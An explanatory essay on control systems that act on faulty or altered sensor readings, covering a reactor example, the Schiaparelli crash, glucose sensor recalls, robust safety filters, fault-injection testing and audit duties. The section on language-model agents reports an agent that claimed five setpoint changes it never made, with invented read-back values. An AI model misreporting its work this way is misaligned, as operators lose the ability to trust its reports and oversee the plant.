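Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic economic argument for keeping options open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when development can't be reversed and later information may show that it was a mistake. Developing now gives up the chance to use that information, so even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk has to reduce the expected benefit of development to reflect the lost option. Quenching the reactor gives up an option in the same way.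 The option to decide after the check is worth 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 of a batch.

But waiting can be irreversible too. If the liquid really is above 190 °C, the reaction may run away before the check is finished. Let *w* be the chance that this happens when the liquid is above the limit. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.05 + *p* × [(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 100].

At *p* = 2.3 per cent, waiting is still cheaper than quenching as long as *w* is below about 41 per cent. For an uncertainty of 1.0 °C and a perfect check, the best action at each estimated temperature is:

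| Chance that waiting makes the quench too late | Continue (°C) | Reduce the feed and check (°C) | Quench (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 186.7 | 186.7–191.6 | Above 191.6 |
| 10% | Below 186.7 | 186.7–188.6 | Above 188.6 |
| 50% | Below 186.9 | 186.9–187.9 | Above 187.9 |
| 100% | Below 187.7 | Never | Above 187.7 |

Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore favours the action that keeps more options open, which isn't always the one that looks like doing nothing. For example, continuing at full feed near the limit gives up the option of a safe quench.

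How long the controller can wait depends on how fast the reactor is heating. At 0.5 °C a second, liquid at 188 °C reaches the 190 °C limit in 4 seconds. The controller's response also needs 4 seconds to take effect, so there is no time for a check. If reducing the feed immediately slows the heating to 0.1 °C a second, the liquid takes 20 seconds to reach the limit, which leaves 16 for the check. If the liquid is actually at 189 °C, only 6 seconds are left for the check. Software can read another thermometer in that time, but a technician can't walk to the vessel with a portable one.

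The check also has to be precise enough to change the decision. Suppose the thermocouple, which has a standard uncertainty of 2 °C, also reads 188 °C. The weighted average is still 188 °C, and its uncertainty falls only to 0.9 °C, so the chance of being above the limit is 1.3 per cent. Quenching is still the better choice under the two-option rule. An independent thermometer with an uncertainty of 0.5 °C and the same reading would reduce the chance to a few in a million. The thermocouple is useful for detecting gross faults, but it isn't precise enough to resolve a difference of 2 °C. Another platinum thermometer from the same workshop can't do so reliably either, because it shares the calibration error.

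### Schiaparelli

On 19 October 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli released its parachute far too early because its software had calculated that the lander was below the surface of Mars. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the European Space Agency's inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired.

The parachute opened at 14:45:23 UTC, at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. For a moment it turned faster than its inertial measurement unit could register, so the unit raised a flag to show that its output was at the maximum. The failure then developed in six steps:

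1. The flag stayed up for about one second. All that time, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate, while it was really swinging back and forth.
2. Adding up this false rotation gave an error of about 165° in the lander's estimated attitude, the direction in which it pointed. The software now treated the lander as almost upside down, although it soon hung nearly still under its parachute.
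3. At 14:46:19 the radar came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km, for example, would become an altitude of −3.9 km.
4. The software compared the radar with the altitude and speed from the inertial unit, and the comparison failed for more than 5 seconds. It then used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that a landing without it was impossible.
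5. A negative altitude satisfied the condition for releasing the parachute and the back shell, which separated at 14:46:49.
6. The braking thrusters started two seconds later. The software switched them off when a combination of height and speed fell below a set level, and the negative altitude met that condition immediately. They fired for the minimum of 3 seconds instead of the 30 that ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives as planned.

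The lander was then about 3.7 km up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

The inertial unit worked as built. The project team believed the flag would stay up for only 15 milliseconds, and nobody measured the actual time when the unit was delivered. At the same false rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an attitude error of about 2.5°. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that with that error the landing would probably have succeeded, and that nobody would have found the other weaknesses.

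One of those weaknesses was that nothing on board checked whether the altitude was plausible. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks. An altitude can't be negative, and it can't change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. The attitude estimate was just as implausible, because it had the radar pointing at the sky, where it would have received no echoes from the ground. The designers had expected any conflict between the instruments to come from the radar, so the software never checked the attitude. HAKUTO-R's software later did the opposite and rejected readings from a working rangefinder.

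The comparison in step 4 detected the problem, but its result couldn't change what the software did next. After 5 seconds of disagreement, the software took an irreversible action based on the disputed value. It had time to do something else, because the planned landing was still 76 seconds away when the parachute came off. At that height, a few more seconds on the parachute would have added little risk, but close to the ground the same delay could have caused a crash, since the parachute alone couldn't slow the lander enough.

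Rejecting the negative altitude wouldn't have been enough either, because the lander would still have needed a correct one. The inquiry recommended back-up modes to provide it. For instance, the radar could have determined the lander's attitude relative to the vertical, and the board believed a soft landing might still have been possible. Tolker-Nielsen also reports that a constant shortage of money led the project to give up duplicate electronics, and that pressure to meet the launch date made shortcuts in fault handling more likely.

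### The glucose sensor recall

Schiaparelli's software took a dangerous action because of a false value. A false value can also cause harm by triggering an action that people normally consider safe.

In November 2025 Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. These reports don't establish that the sensors caused every case. Abbott's earlier worldwide count was 736 severe events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the fault, with 57 of the events and none of the deaths in the United States.

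People usually respond to a low glucose reading by eating carbohydrate and skipping or delaying insulin. This is sensible when the reading may be right, because very low glucose can make a person lose consciousness quickly, while moderately high glucose usually does harm more slowly. One unnecessary snack or late dose normally does little damage. But if the sensor keeps giving false low readings, the person repeats the response and glucose keeps rising. The FDA attributes the danger to false readings over an extended period.

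The notice doesn't explain how an automated insulin pump would respond. The FDA mentions connected insulin devices when it explains where users can find the sensor's serial number, and it says the sensors work with connected devices on which the user makes treatment decisions manually. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) reports that the FDA had approved one program that adjusts insulin automatically for type 2 as well as type 1 diabetes. A program acting on a falsely low reading would presumably reduce or stop the insulin, as a person would. It isn't clear whether that happened in any of the reported cases.

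A designer can't solve the problem by always assuming that glucose is higher than the reading. ACP reports that in September 2024 the FDA announced a recall of other Libre 3 sensors because they could read falsely high. Someone who trusts such a reading may take too much insulin, which can cause severe low glucose.

Vandhna Sharma, an endocrinologist interviewed in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), advises patients to do a finger-stick test whenever their glucose sensor reads low. The test measures glucose in the blood directly, so it isn't affected by the manufacturing fault in the recalled sensors. The two readings can differ even when both devices work, because the sensor may lag by as much as 15 minutes. Sharma also tells patients to compare the sensor reading with how they feel. Neither check helps a patient who is asleep while an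 insulin pump responds to the readings automatically.

A pump can also stop when the glucose reading is correct. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes a separate recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which could falsely detect a blockage. The pump then suspended insulin delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault. Suspending insulin is a reasonable first response to a suspected blockage, but it becomes dangerous if nobody restarts delivery.

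A safe response therefore needs a time limit, as a held value does. If reduced feed loses another 0.05 of a batch every ten minutes, after 3 hours and 20 minutes it will have lost as much as a quench would. Someone should find out which thermometer is wrong long before then.

### Safe state, simpler controller or human decision

When the controller can no longer rely on its inputs, it can bring the process to a safe state, switch to a simpler controller, or leave the decision to a person. Each fallback depends on a different condition.

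| Fallback | Works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | The state stays harmless for as long as the fault may last | Stopping does harm, as with a robot bearing a load, or the stop lasts too long, as with an insulin pump |
| Simpler controller | It uses inputs that the fault hasn't altered | It reads the same held or forced value |
| Human decision | The person has time and independent evidence | The process is too fast, or the display shows the altered values |

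Moving to a safe state requires less information than any other fallback. Quenching the reactor, for example, doesn't require an exact temperature reading, and a separate device can trigger the quench. But moving to a safe state can also be the most expensive fallback, so engineers may be tempted to set the threshold for it too high, and operators may be tempted to disable it after a few false trips. It also isn't always available, since a lander in its final descent can reach a safe state only by landing successfully.

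A simpler controller keeps the process running, as the existing rule-based controllers did in Google's building tests. Such a controller is easier to test than a learned one, but it can still act on a false input. In the reactor, a rule that adjusts the feed according to thermometer 1 is no use when thermometer 1 has frozen. A better rule would keep the feed low and use only the thermocouple. Some steps don't need a sensor reading. Schiaparelli dropped its front heat shield on a timer, 40 seconds after the parachute opened, and that step worked despite the attitude error. A timer can't respond to anything unexpected, so it is better as a limit on when an action may happen than as its only trigger.

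Handing over also takes time, and the simpler fallback controller must be able to handle the state it receives. A fallback that can keep the reactor safe if it takes over at 185 °C may be unable to do so at 189 °C. The learned controller therefore has to hand over while the fallback can still succeed, which may be before anything has visibly gone wrong.

People are the most flexible fallback, because they can notice evidence that no designer connected to the controller. Their main limitation is that they often see the same altered values as the controller. On the offshore platform, damping smoothed the level signal for both the staff and the safety system. Stuxnet sent its recorded readings to the control room. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the fault display named the only working sensor as faulty. Asking a person to approve a quench based on such a display delays the quench and adds little protection.

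The objection is weaker when the person has another source of information. The Lufthansa pilots could feel and see that the nose was dropping, and a person with diabetes may notice that they have no symptoms to match a low reading. Ground staff identified the sensors that were probably frozen, but only 48 minutes after the dive began. In a reactor that can run away in 16 seconds, an operator doesn't have time to diagnose a fault before deciding what to do.

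Human review is a separate safeguard only if the operator can see the unaltered readings, their ages and any marks for held or forced values, along with at least one gauge that bypasses the controller's software. The designer must also decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Schiaparelli's software proceeded when its 5 seconds ran out. For the reactor, it is safer to keep the feed reduced until someone confirms the temperature, and to quench if the estimate reaches the guard band in the meantime.

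These fallbacks can work together. When the thermometers disagree, the controller can reduce the feed immediately, pass control to the simple rule and alert the operator. The separate trip can still quench the reactor at any time. None of these steps prevents a later one, so an early mistake can still be corrected.

### Safety constraints that allow for measurement error

A guard band sets one temperature at which the controller must act. In a moving system, the safe action also depends on how fast the system is approaching the limit. Control engineers can express this with a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. A program called a safety filter then changes the controller's command as little as possible so that *h* never falls too fast:

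rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*.

For the reactor, *h* can be 190 minus the temperature in °C. With *α* = 0.1 per second, the maximum allowed heating rate falls as the liquid nears the limit, from 0.8 °C per second at 182 °C to 0.2 °C per second at 188 °C and zero at 190 °C.

This protects the reactor only if the temperature estimate is correct. If the true temperature may be up to 2 °C higher than the estimate, the filter has to assume that it is, so it permits heating of 0.6 °C a second at an estimate of 182 °C and none at 188 °C. For a single temperature, this correction lowers the limit by 2 °C. In a robot, an error in the estimated position can also change the effect of a command. A step to the left that should take the robot away from an obstacle takes it closer if the obstacle is actually on its left.

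In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Dean, Taylor and colleagues introduced a general correction, a filter that adds a margin to cover errors in estimating the system's state from measurements. They also studied how the worst-case error of a learned perception model relates to the density of its training data, since the model is likely to be less accurate where it has seen few examples. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues addressed the problem of handing over too late by combining the method with backup sets. These sets are built around a known backup controller and contain only states that the controller can keep safe. They tested the combined method in simulation and on a Segway that estimated its state from a stereo camera.

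A margin large enough to guarantee safety under a big error may leave no command that satisfies the constraint. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two groups of later methods. Point-based methods start from the estimated state and add a margin. They tend to allow collisions as the error grows, because the margin either doesn't adapt or loses part of its guarantee. Set-based methods look for one command that is safe in every state the robot might be in. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, steering either way would be unsafe in some of those states, so the robot slows down or stops in front of it.

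Rober and colleagues propose a compromise. Their first filter assumes the worst case for the part of the motion that doesn't depend on the command, but judges the command's effect at the estimated state, so the robot can choose a side. Because the filter doesn't assume the worst case for the command's effect, it can't guarantee safety in advance, but the software can check each command after calculating it. A command that passes is safe for every state within the error bound. Their second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

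They tested the filters on a simulated quadrotor drone with a constant error in its estimated state, using 1,000 flights for each method. At a medium error setting, the results were:

| Filter | Collisions | Flights that ran out of time | Calculation per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Adaptive point-based filter (R-CBF-QP) | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Set-based filter (Duality CBF) | 0% | 2% | 45.28 |
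| New filter with worst-case calculation | 0% | 0% | 2.27 |
| New filter with neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |

The comparison doesn't include the original measurement-robust filter of 2020. The set-based filter was also safe in this test. Its main disadvantage was that each step took 45 milliseconds, which limited it to about 22 commands a second.

Rober and colleagues then tested the neural filter on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in 3 of 10 trials with a standard barrier function and in none of 10 with the neural filter. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as about 26 per cent, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

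All these filters need a limit on the error. In the robot trials, the researchers set it to cover the errors they expected, including the one they had added. A limit chosen for live readings doesn't suit altered ones. Schiaparelli's attitude estimate was wrong by 165°, and a filter that allowed for an error of a few degrees would have accepted the same negative altitude.

When provenance is reliable, the filter can set a different error limit for each type of value. If the reactor's thermometer fails at 182 °C and the system holds that reading, the possible error starts at 2 °C and grows by 0.5 °C a second. The filter permits heating of 0.6 °C a second at first, 0.2 °C a second after 8 seconds and none after 12. If the controller takes 4 seconds to respond, it has to start acting after 8 seconds, so that is the age limit for a held value at that temperature. If nothing marks the value as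 held, the filter keeps allowing for an error of only 2 °C and permitting heating of 0.6 °C a second.

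## Testing and auditing the system with altered and missing inputs

Age limits, quality marks and fallbacks can each look right in the design and still fail together when a reading goes missing. Engineers test for this with fault injection, in which they deliberately alter the inputs while they know the true temperature and watch what the controller does.

### Injecting faults into the reactor's data path

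The tester first lists every point where a value can change. For the reactor, these are the thermowell, the transmitter, the cable, the input card, the control program, the gateway, the historian, the software that prepares the inputs, and the model itself. The model is easy to overlook, but it can also replace values. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes an agent that rejects an observation it classifies as too corrupted and acts on its own prediction instead. The agent makes this substitution after the last point where a quality flag could record it.

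Where a fault occurs can matter as much as its size. In one test in *LIBERO-RIG*, a robot model did just as well when the arm position it received was completely wrong. But position noise of 2 cm in the controller that carries out its commands cut the model's success rate from 96 to 47 per cent.

At each point, the tester runs the same simulated batch with and without the alteration and records whether the flag reached the model, whether the stated uncertainty widened and whether the action changed. The tester must also record the true temperature, because a control loop can hide a sensor fault. If every thermometer reads 3 °C low, the controller lets the liquid warm until they read 182 °C. The readings then look correct, but the liquid is at 185 °C. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) notes the same problem in building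 controls.

In the table below, the liquid starts at 182 °C and heats by 0.5 °C a second unless a row gives other temperatures. A frozen sensor keeps sending the same value as if it were new, while software that holds a value has detected that the link failed.

| Alteration | What the tester injects | What should reach the model | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Thermometer 1 keeps sending 182.0 °C with new timestamps | A disagreement mark once the others read 3.4 °C higher, after about 7 seconds | The controller stops using thermometer 1 and follows the other two |
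| Held | All three links fail and the gateway repeats the last readings | "Held", the age and a growing uncertainty | The controller reduces the feed within 3 seconds |
| Clamped | The liquid is at 230 °C and all three thermometers read 200 °C | "At upper limit", with no upper bound on the temperature | The controller reduces the feed and the separate trip quenches the reaction |
| Delayed | Every reading arrives 10 seconds late | An age of 10 seconds and a wider uncertainty | The controller treats the readings as expired and reduces the feed |
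| Averaged | 50 seconds at 180 °C and 10 at 192 °C arrive as 182 °C | "Averaged", with the highest recent reading | The controller quenches because of the 192 °C |
| Imputed | Software fills in thermometer 1 from thermometer 2 | "Estimated", and an uncertainty of at least 0.82 °C for the mean, not 0.76 °C | The vote counts two thermometers, not three |
| Mislabelled | A simulated 182 °C arrives as a live reading while the liquid is at 188 °C | A failed signature or a disagreement mark | The controller ignores the value and uses the other two |
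| Two wrong together | Thermometers 1 and 2 read 181 °C while the liquid is at 189 °C | A disagreement mark and an uncertainty wide enough to include 189 °C | The controller reduces the feed and keeps thermometer 3 |
| Silent during the event | All three transmitters cut out at 185 °C | "No value" | The controller reduces the feed at once, without a hold or an estimate |

A controller that always reduced the feed would pass most of these rows, so the tester also needs runs in which the feed should stay unchanged. These include a run with unaltered readings and a cool reactor, and one with a two-second hold at 150 °C.

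The three records are most useful together. If the flag arrived but the action stayed the same when it should have changed, the model probably never learned to use the flag. If the action was right but no flag arrived, the model may have relied on a cue that will be absent next time. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often a fallback succeeds after an injected fault and how long it takes. For the reactor, a fallback that takes 20 seconds counts as a failure even if it works.

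Tests also need to vary the timing of faults and the system's surroundings, since earlier tests missed the double spike in sensor data on Qantas flight 72 and the crater rim that led to HAKUTO-R's altitude error. A tester can inject two faults in a row, change the interval between them in small steps, and then repeat the series with a more reactive raw material.

Most of this work belongs in simulation. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) provides simulators of a stirred-tank reactor and a mixing unit with configurable faults. The next stage is to connect the real controller and gateway to a simulated reactor and test whether the real network preserves the flags. The last few tests can use the real vessel filled with something harmless, such as water.

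### Checking the stated uncertainty

If the software gives a 95 per cent interval with each temperature, about 95 per cent of those intervals should contain the true value. To check this, the tester compares the intervals with a more accurate reference and counts how many contain the reference value. In 400 independent cases, a correct method should produce about 380 such intervals, and the count will usually fall between 371 and 389.

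Testers have to count how often the intervals contain the true value separately for original and altered values. Suppose a test has 1,900 original values and 100 held or imputed ones. The intervals contain the true value in 1,843 of the original cases and 57 of the altered ones, which makes 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95 per cent. But the intervals for altered values fail 43 per cent of the time, and a warning to the controller matters most for those values. Each kind of alteration therefore needs its own few hundred cases, which software can generate by holding, delaying or deleting stored live readings.

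Consecutive readings aren't independent cases, because a calibration error stays the same from one second to the next. For the mean of the three thermometers, the 95 per cent interval is ±1.5 °C. If this plant's shared calibration error is 1.2 °C, only about 73 per cent of its intervals will contain the true temperature, even though the method is right on average across plants. The reference thermometer should come from another workshop, or the shared error will cancel out of the comparison. For a clamped reading, the test should instead check whether the true temperature was at or above the stated bound.

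### What 300 clean runs show

If a system fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it completes *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 300, this is 4.9 per cent, so 300 runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs. With one failure in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then fix the fault, the count starts again because the system has changed.

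A limit of 1 per cent may not be enough. If the links fail 20 times a year during heating and the controller mishandles one failure in a hundred, there would be a runaway every five years on average. The separate trip has to protect against that risk.

The runs also have to be independent. Replaying one recorded fault 300 times to a controller that always responds the same way is a single test. The starting temperature, heating rate, noise and moment of failure should vary between runs, with each condition appearing roughly as often as it will in the plant. Nine points in the data path and nine alterations give 81 combinations, which would take 24,300 runs at 300 each. Some combinations make no sense, such as a clamped value in the thermowell, but enough remain that most runs have to be simulated.

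The result holds only for the conditions tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence still applies after a significant change to the system or its task. For the reactor, such changes include a new transmitter, gateway program or raw material, or a retrained model.

### Training data that differs from live readings

A controller trained on the data historian's record receives different inputs in operation. Testing it on another part of the same record won't reveal the difference, because the test data went through the same compression, gap-filling and cleaning.

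Engineers can check directly whether differences between the live inputs and the training data change the model's recommendations. For a month, software logs the inputs exactly as the live model receives them. Engineers then export the same month through the process that produced the training data, line up the two versions, run the model on both and measure how often the recommended action differs. Upsets need a separate figure, because recommendations that agree 98 per cent of the time still differ for about 14 hours a month, and those may be the hours when the temperature changed fastest.

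Simple statistics can show why the live data and the training data differ. If repeated values are common in the live data but rare in the training data, someone probably removed the held values from it. Too many points on straight lines in the training data indicate compression. Engineers can also train a small program to tell the two versions apart. If it does no better than guessing, the versions are probably similar enough, but if it is right 90 per cent of the time, the inputs it relies on are the ones to check. The best remedy is to train the next model on the logged live inputs, with their marks.

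After launch, a monitor can watch for readings unlike those in the training data. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built one for a simulated chemical plant using principal component analysis, which finds patterns in how readings rise and fall together. The monitor learned these patterns from 3,040 samples of normal operation. It measures how far the plant has moved along them and, separately, how far the current readings deviate from them. When a pressure sensor began to read low, the second measure revealed the fault within a minute, long before the first reacted strongly. The monitor took 8.5 minutes to detect a vent valve's gradual loss of capacity, which would be too slow for the reactor. Such a monitor also has to learn from live readings, or it will treat any mismatch between them and its training data as a fault.

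### Experiments with robots and vehicles

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), one of the largest tests of corrupted robot inputs so far, tested six models in about 196,000 simulated trials. The models completed 93 to 99 per cent of their tasks with normal images, 17 to 35 per cent when one camera's images were delayed, frozen or replayed, and 10 to 29 per cent when one camera view was removed.

The models still succeeded 81 to 93 per cent of the time when the target object was masked in the images, probably because they had learned where the object usually is. When the researchers put a different object in that place, π0.5's success rate fell from 97 to 22 per cent. An unchanged score after a fault may therefore mean that the model wasn't using the input, so a tester has to change the input's content as well as remove it.

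The same benchmark tests imputation. LingBot-VA, a model that can predict future camera images, received one real image at the start and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97 to 54 per cent, and from 98 to 22 per cent in the longest tasks. An agent that replaces surprising inputs with predictions needs a limit on how long it can do so, for the same reason that a held value needs a time limit.

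The researchers also ran 200 trials on a real robot arm, ten for each combination of task, model and condition. The success rates for four of the five conditions were:

| Condition of the scene camera | π0.5, pick and place | LaWAM, pick and place | π0.5, move an object | LaWAM, move an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Black image | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Target hidden in this view only | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
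| Delayed by one planning cycle | 20% | 30% | 100% | 40% |

The delay did not visibly harm π0.5's performance in the short task, but it made most attempts at the longer one fail. With a black image, π0.5 failed all ten attempts at picking and placing here, but in the experiments by Suh and colleagues it succeeded in nine of ten attempts on a real arm with the scene camera black. The robots, tasks and training differed, so neither result can be used to predict how another robot would perform.

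Suh and colleagues also show why success rates aren't enough to judge whether a system passes. In two of those nine successes, the arm touched something other than its target, which it never did with normal images. Their simulations also suggest that tests should run for more than 20 steps after a camera freezes. When the wrist camera froze, the direction of the arm's commands stayed close to normal for 20 steps but was almost unrelated to the normal direction by steps 50 to 79.

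Methods that repair bad images also need to be tested on each type of fault separately. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) reports a method that raised a small robot model's success rate from 43 to 57 per cent when Gaussian blur affected the scene camera, but made almost no difference when the fault was motion blur.

There is less evidence for complete driving systems. Detector tests, such as those in simulated snow, measure what the software recognises, not how the car then moves. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) comes closer to testing a whole vehicle, using a language model to write fault tests for a simulation connected to real control hardware. The tests cover eight kinds of sensor fault: wrong gain, offset, stuck value, delay, noise, lost packets, drift and spikes. This list is a good start for any tester, but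 it is limited to sensor and network faults. Testers would need to add imputed and mislabelled values, which software creates.

### Language-model agents in plants

Vyas and Mercangöz tested language-model agents on a simulated plant that makes acetone. The agents could change targets and start spare pumps, but conventional controllers moved the valves and a separate safety system could override everything. In 5 of the 20 fault scenarios, a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low.

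Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With agents and a check on each proposed action, it stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios for three of the four language models. The kind of check mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. With that model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when there was no check, 7 when fixed rules checked the proposals, and 15 when a second call to the same model checked them. Each scenario ran only once per set-up, so small differences may be chance, but asking a model to review its own proposals looks like a weak safeguard.

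The experiment included a sensor fault, but it was a limited test of altered readings. The simulated safety system used the true pressure instead of the faulty sensor's reading. One of the checks predicted the effect of each action from an exact copy of the plant's true state, which no real plant has. The fixed rules required the agent to cite evidence from a protected log, but the log recorded current measurements, so it would presumably have contained the false pressure too. The simulation's clock also stopped while the agents were deciding.

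With only the pressure sensor faulty and no agent, the plant ran for about three hours before a high liquid level in the distillation column's reboiler stopped it. A short test that monitored only the reactor's pressure would have missed this.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports on a language-model agent that ran on a real plant with chilled-water and supply-air controls. In 14 runs, 61 of its commands reached a safety layer, which rejected 25. In one run the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, yet it reported five setpoint changes and gave values supposedly read back from the plant for four of them. When it detected that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. The read-back values had no source, so the record of inputs and commands has to come from software that the agent can't write to. In runs with GLM-5.2, 24 to 68 per cent of the factual claims had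 no support in the evidence from that turn, compared with 4 to 19 per cent in runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A language model may also receive a correct reading and ignore it. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) tested models on sensor data that was always correct and found that readings given as numbers had hardly more influence on the answer than chance would produce. The paper attributes this to the format of the readings, not to distrust of sensors. A tester can check for this problem by changing only the reading in the model's input, for example from 182 °C to 192 °C, and seeing whether the recommended action changes.

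### What an auditor can demand

An auditor who sees only a summary of test results can't tell which faults the tester left out. It is reasonable to ask for:

- a map of the data path, with the settings at every point where a value can change
- the live inputs as the model received them, each with its last measurement time, marks and stored entry, together with the outputs
- the results for every combination of fault and location, including the failures, and the means to rerun a few that the auditor picks
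- interval coverage for each kind of altered value
- the comparison between training data and live inputs
- the conditions that trigger the fallback, and the date and result of its last test
- a list of changes since the tests.

The auditor can choose a past decision at random and ask staff to trace it back to the original readings. If they can't, the logging isn't good enough, regardless of what is in the documentation. The fallback needs particular attention when a system uses a language model. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling controls, found that designs using a language model as an adviser don't specify what happens when the model fails.

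Official guidance supports several of these demands. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in industrial plants. Under this guidance, operators should log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and test the components first on separate equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit.

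The guidance leaves the thresholds to the operator. The reactor's controller could hand over control whenever a held value passes its age limit or the thermocouple disagrees with the other thermometers for several seconds. The guidance also doesn't specify whether a quality flag counts as an input, so a buyer should settle that in the contract.

The agencies judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible data. The invented read-back values in *Narrow and Deep* are an example of such data. The acetone experiment doesn't contradict this judgment, since its agents tried to keep production going while a separate system handled safety. The guidance is voluntary, so an auditor can enforce it only where a contract or a regulator requires it.

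### Sending summaries out of the plant

One recommendation in the guidance conflicts with the need for original readings. To keep attackers out, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes the required "features or summaries" to an AI system elsewhere, so that the system never has standing access to the plant's network. But a summary such as a one-minute average can hide a short excursion, and the AI system can't retrieve the original readings from the plant.

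The protection comes from the one-way connection, not from the summarising, so a plant could send the original readings with their marks over the same connection. Readings from 5,000 sensors, totalling about 10 gigabytes a day, would need roughly 1 megabit a second. Confidentiality is a better reason to send less, since the agencies point out that process measurements can reveal what an organisation is doing. In that case, the plant can keep the original readings inside and send each average with the highest and lowest readings, the share of altered values and a reference to the stored originals. The excursion would then be visible outside, and an auditor on site could check the rest.

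An hourly summary may be enough for an AI that recommends maintenance, which is the guidance's example. But a model that controls the feed should run inside the plant's network, where it has direct access to the readings.

### Duties under European law

The EU AI Act requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically, and Article 15 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans. Providers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Neither article mentions quality flags or original readings, so a log that complies with the Act could still be useless for tracing a held value.

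These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. A controller that only optimises the feed of a private chemical reactor, with a separate safety trip, may belong to neither group.

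The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand foreseeable faults without creating a hazard. For machines whose safety functions use self-evolving software, it also requires a record of safety-related decisions to be kept for a year. Robot builders should check the amended AI Act to see which of the two laws governs a given component. For an irreversible action, six months or a year of logs may be too short because an investigation can take longer. The investigation of Qantas flight 72 took three years.
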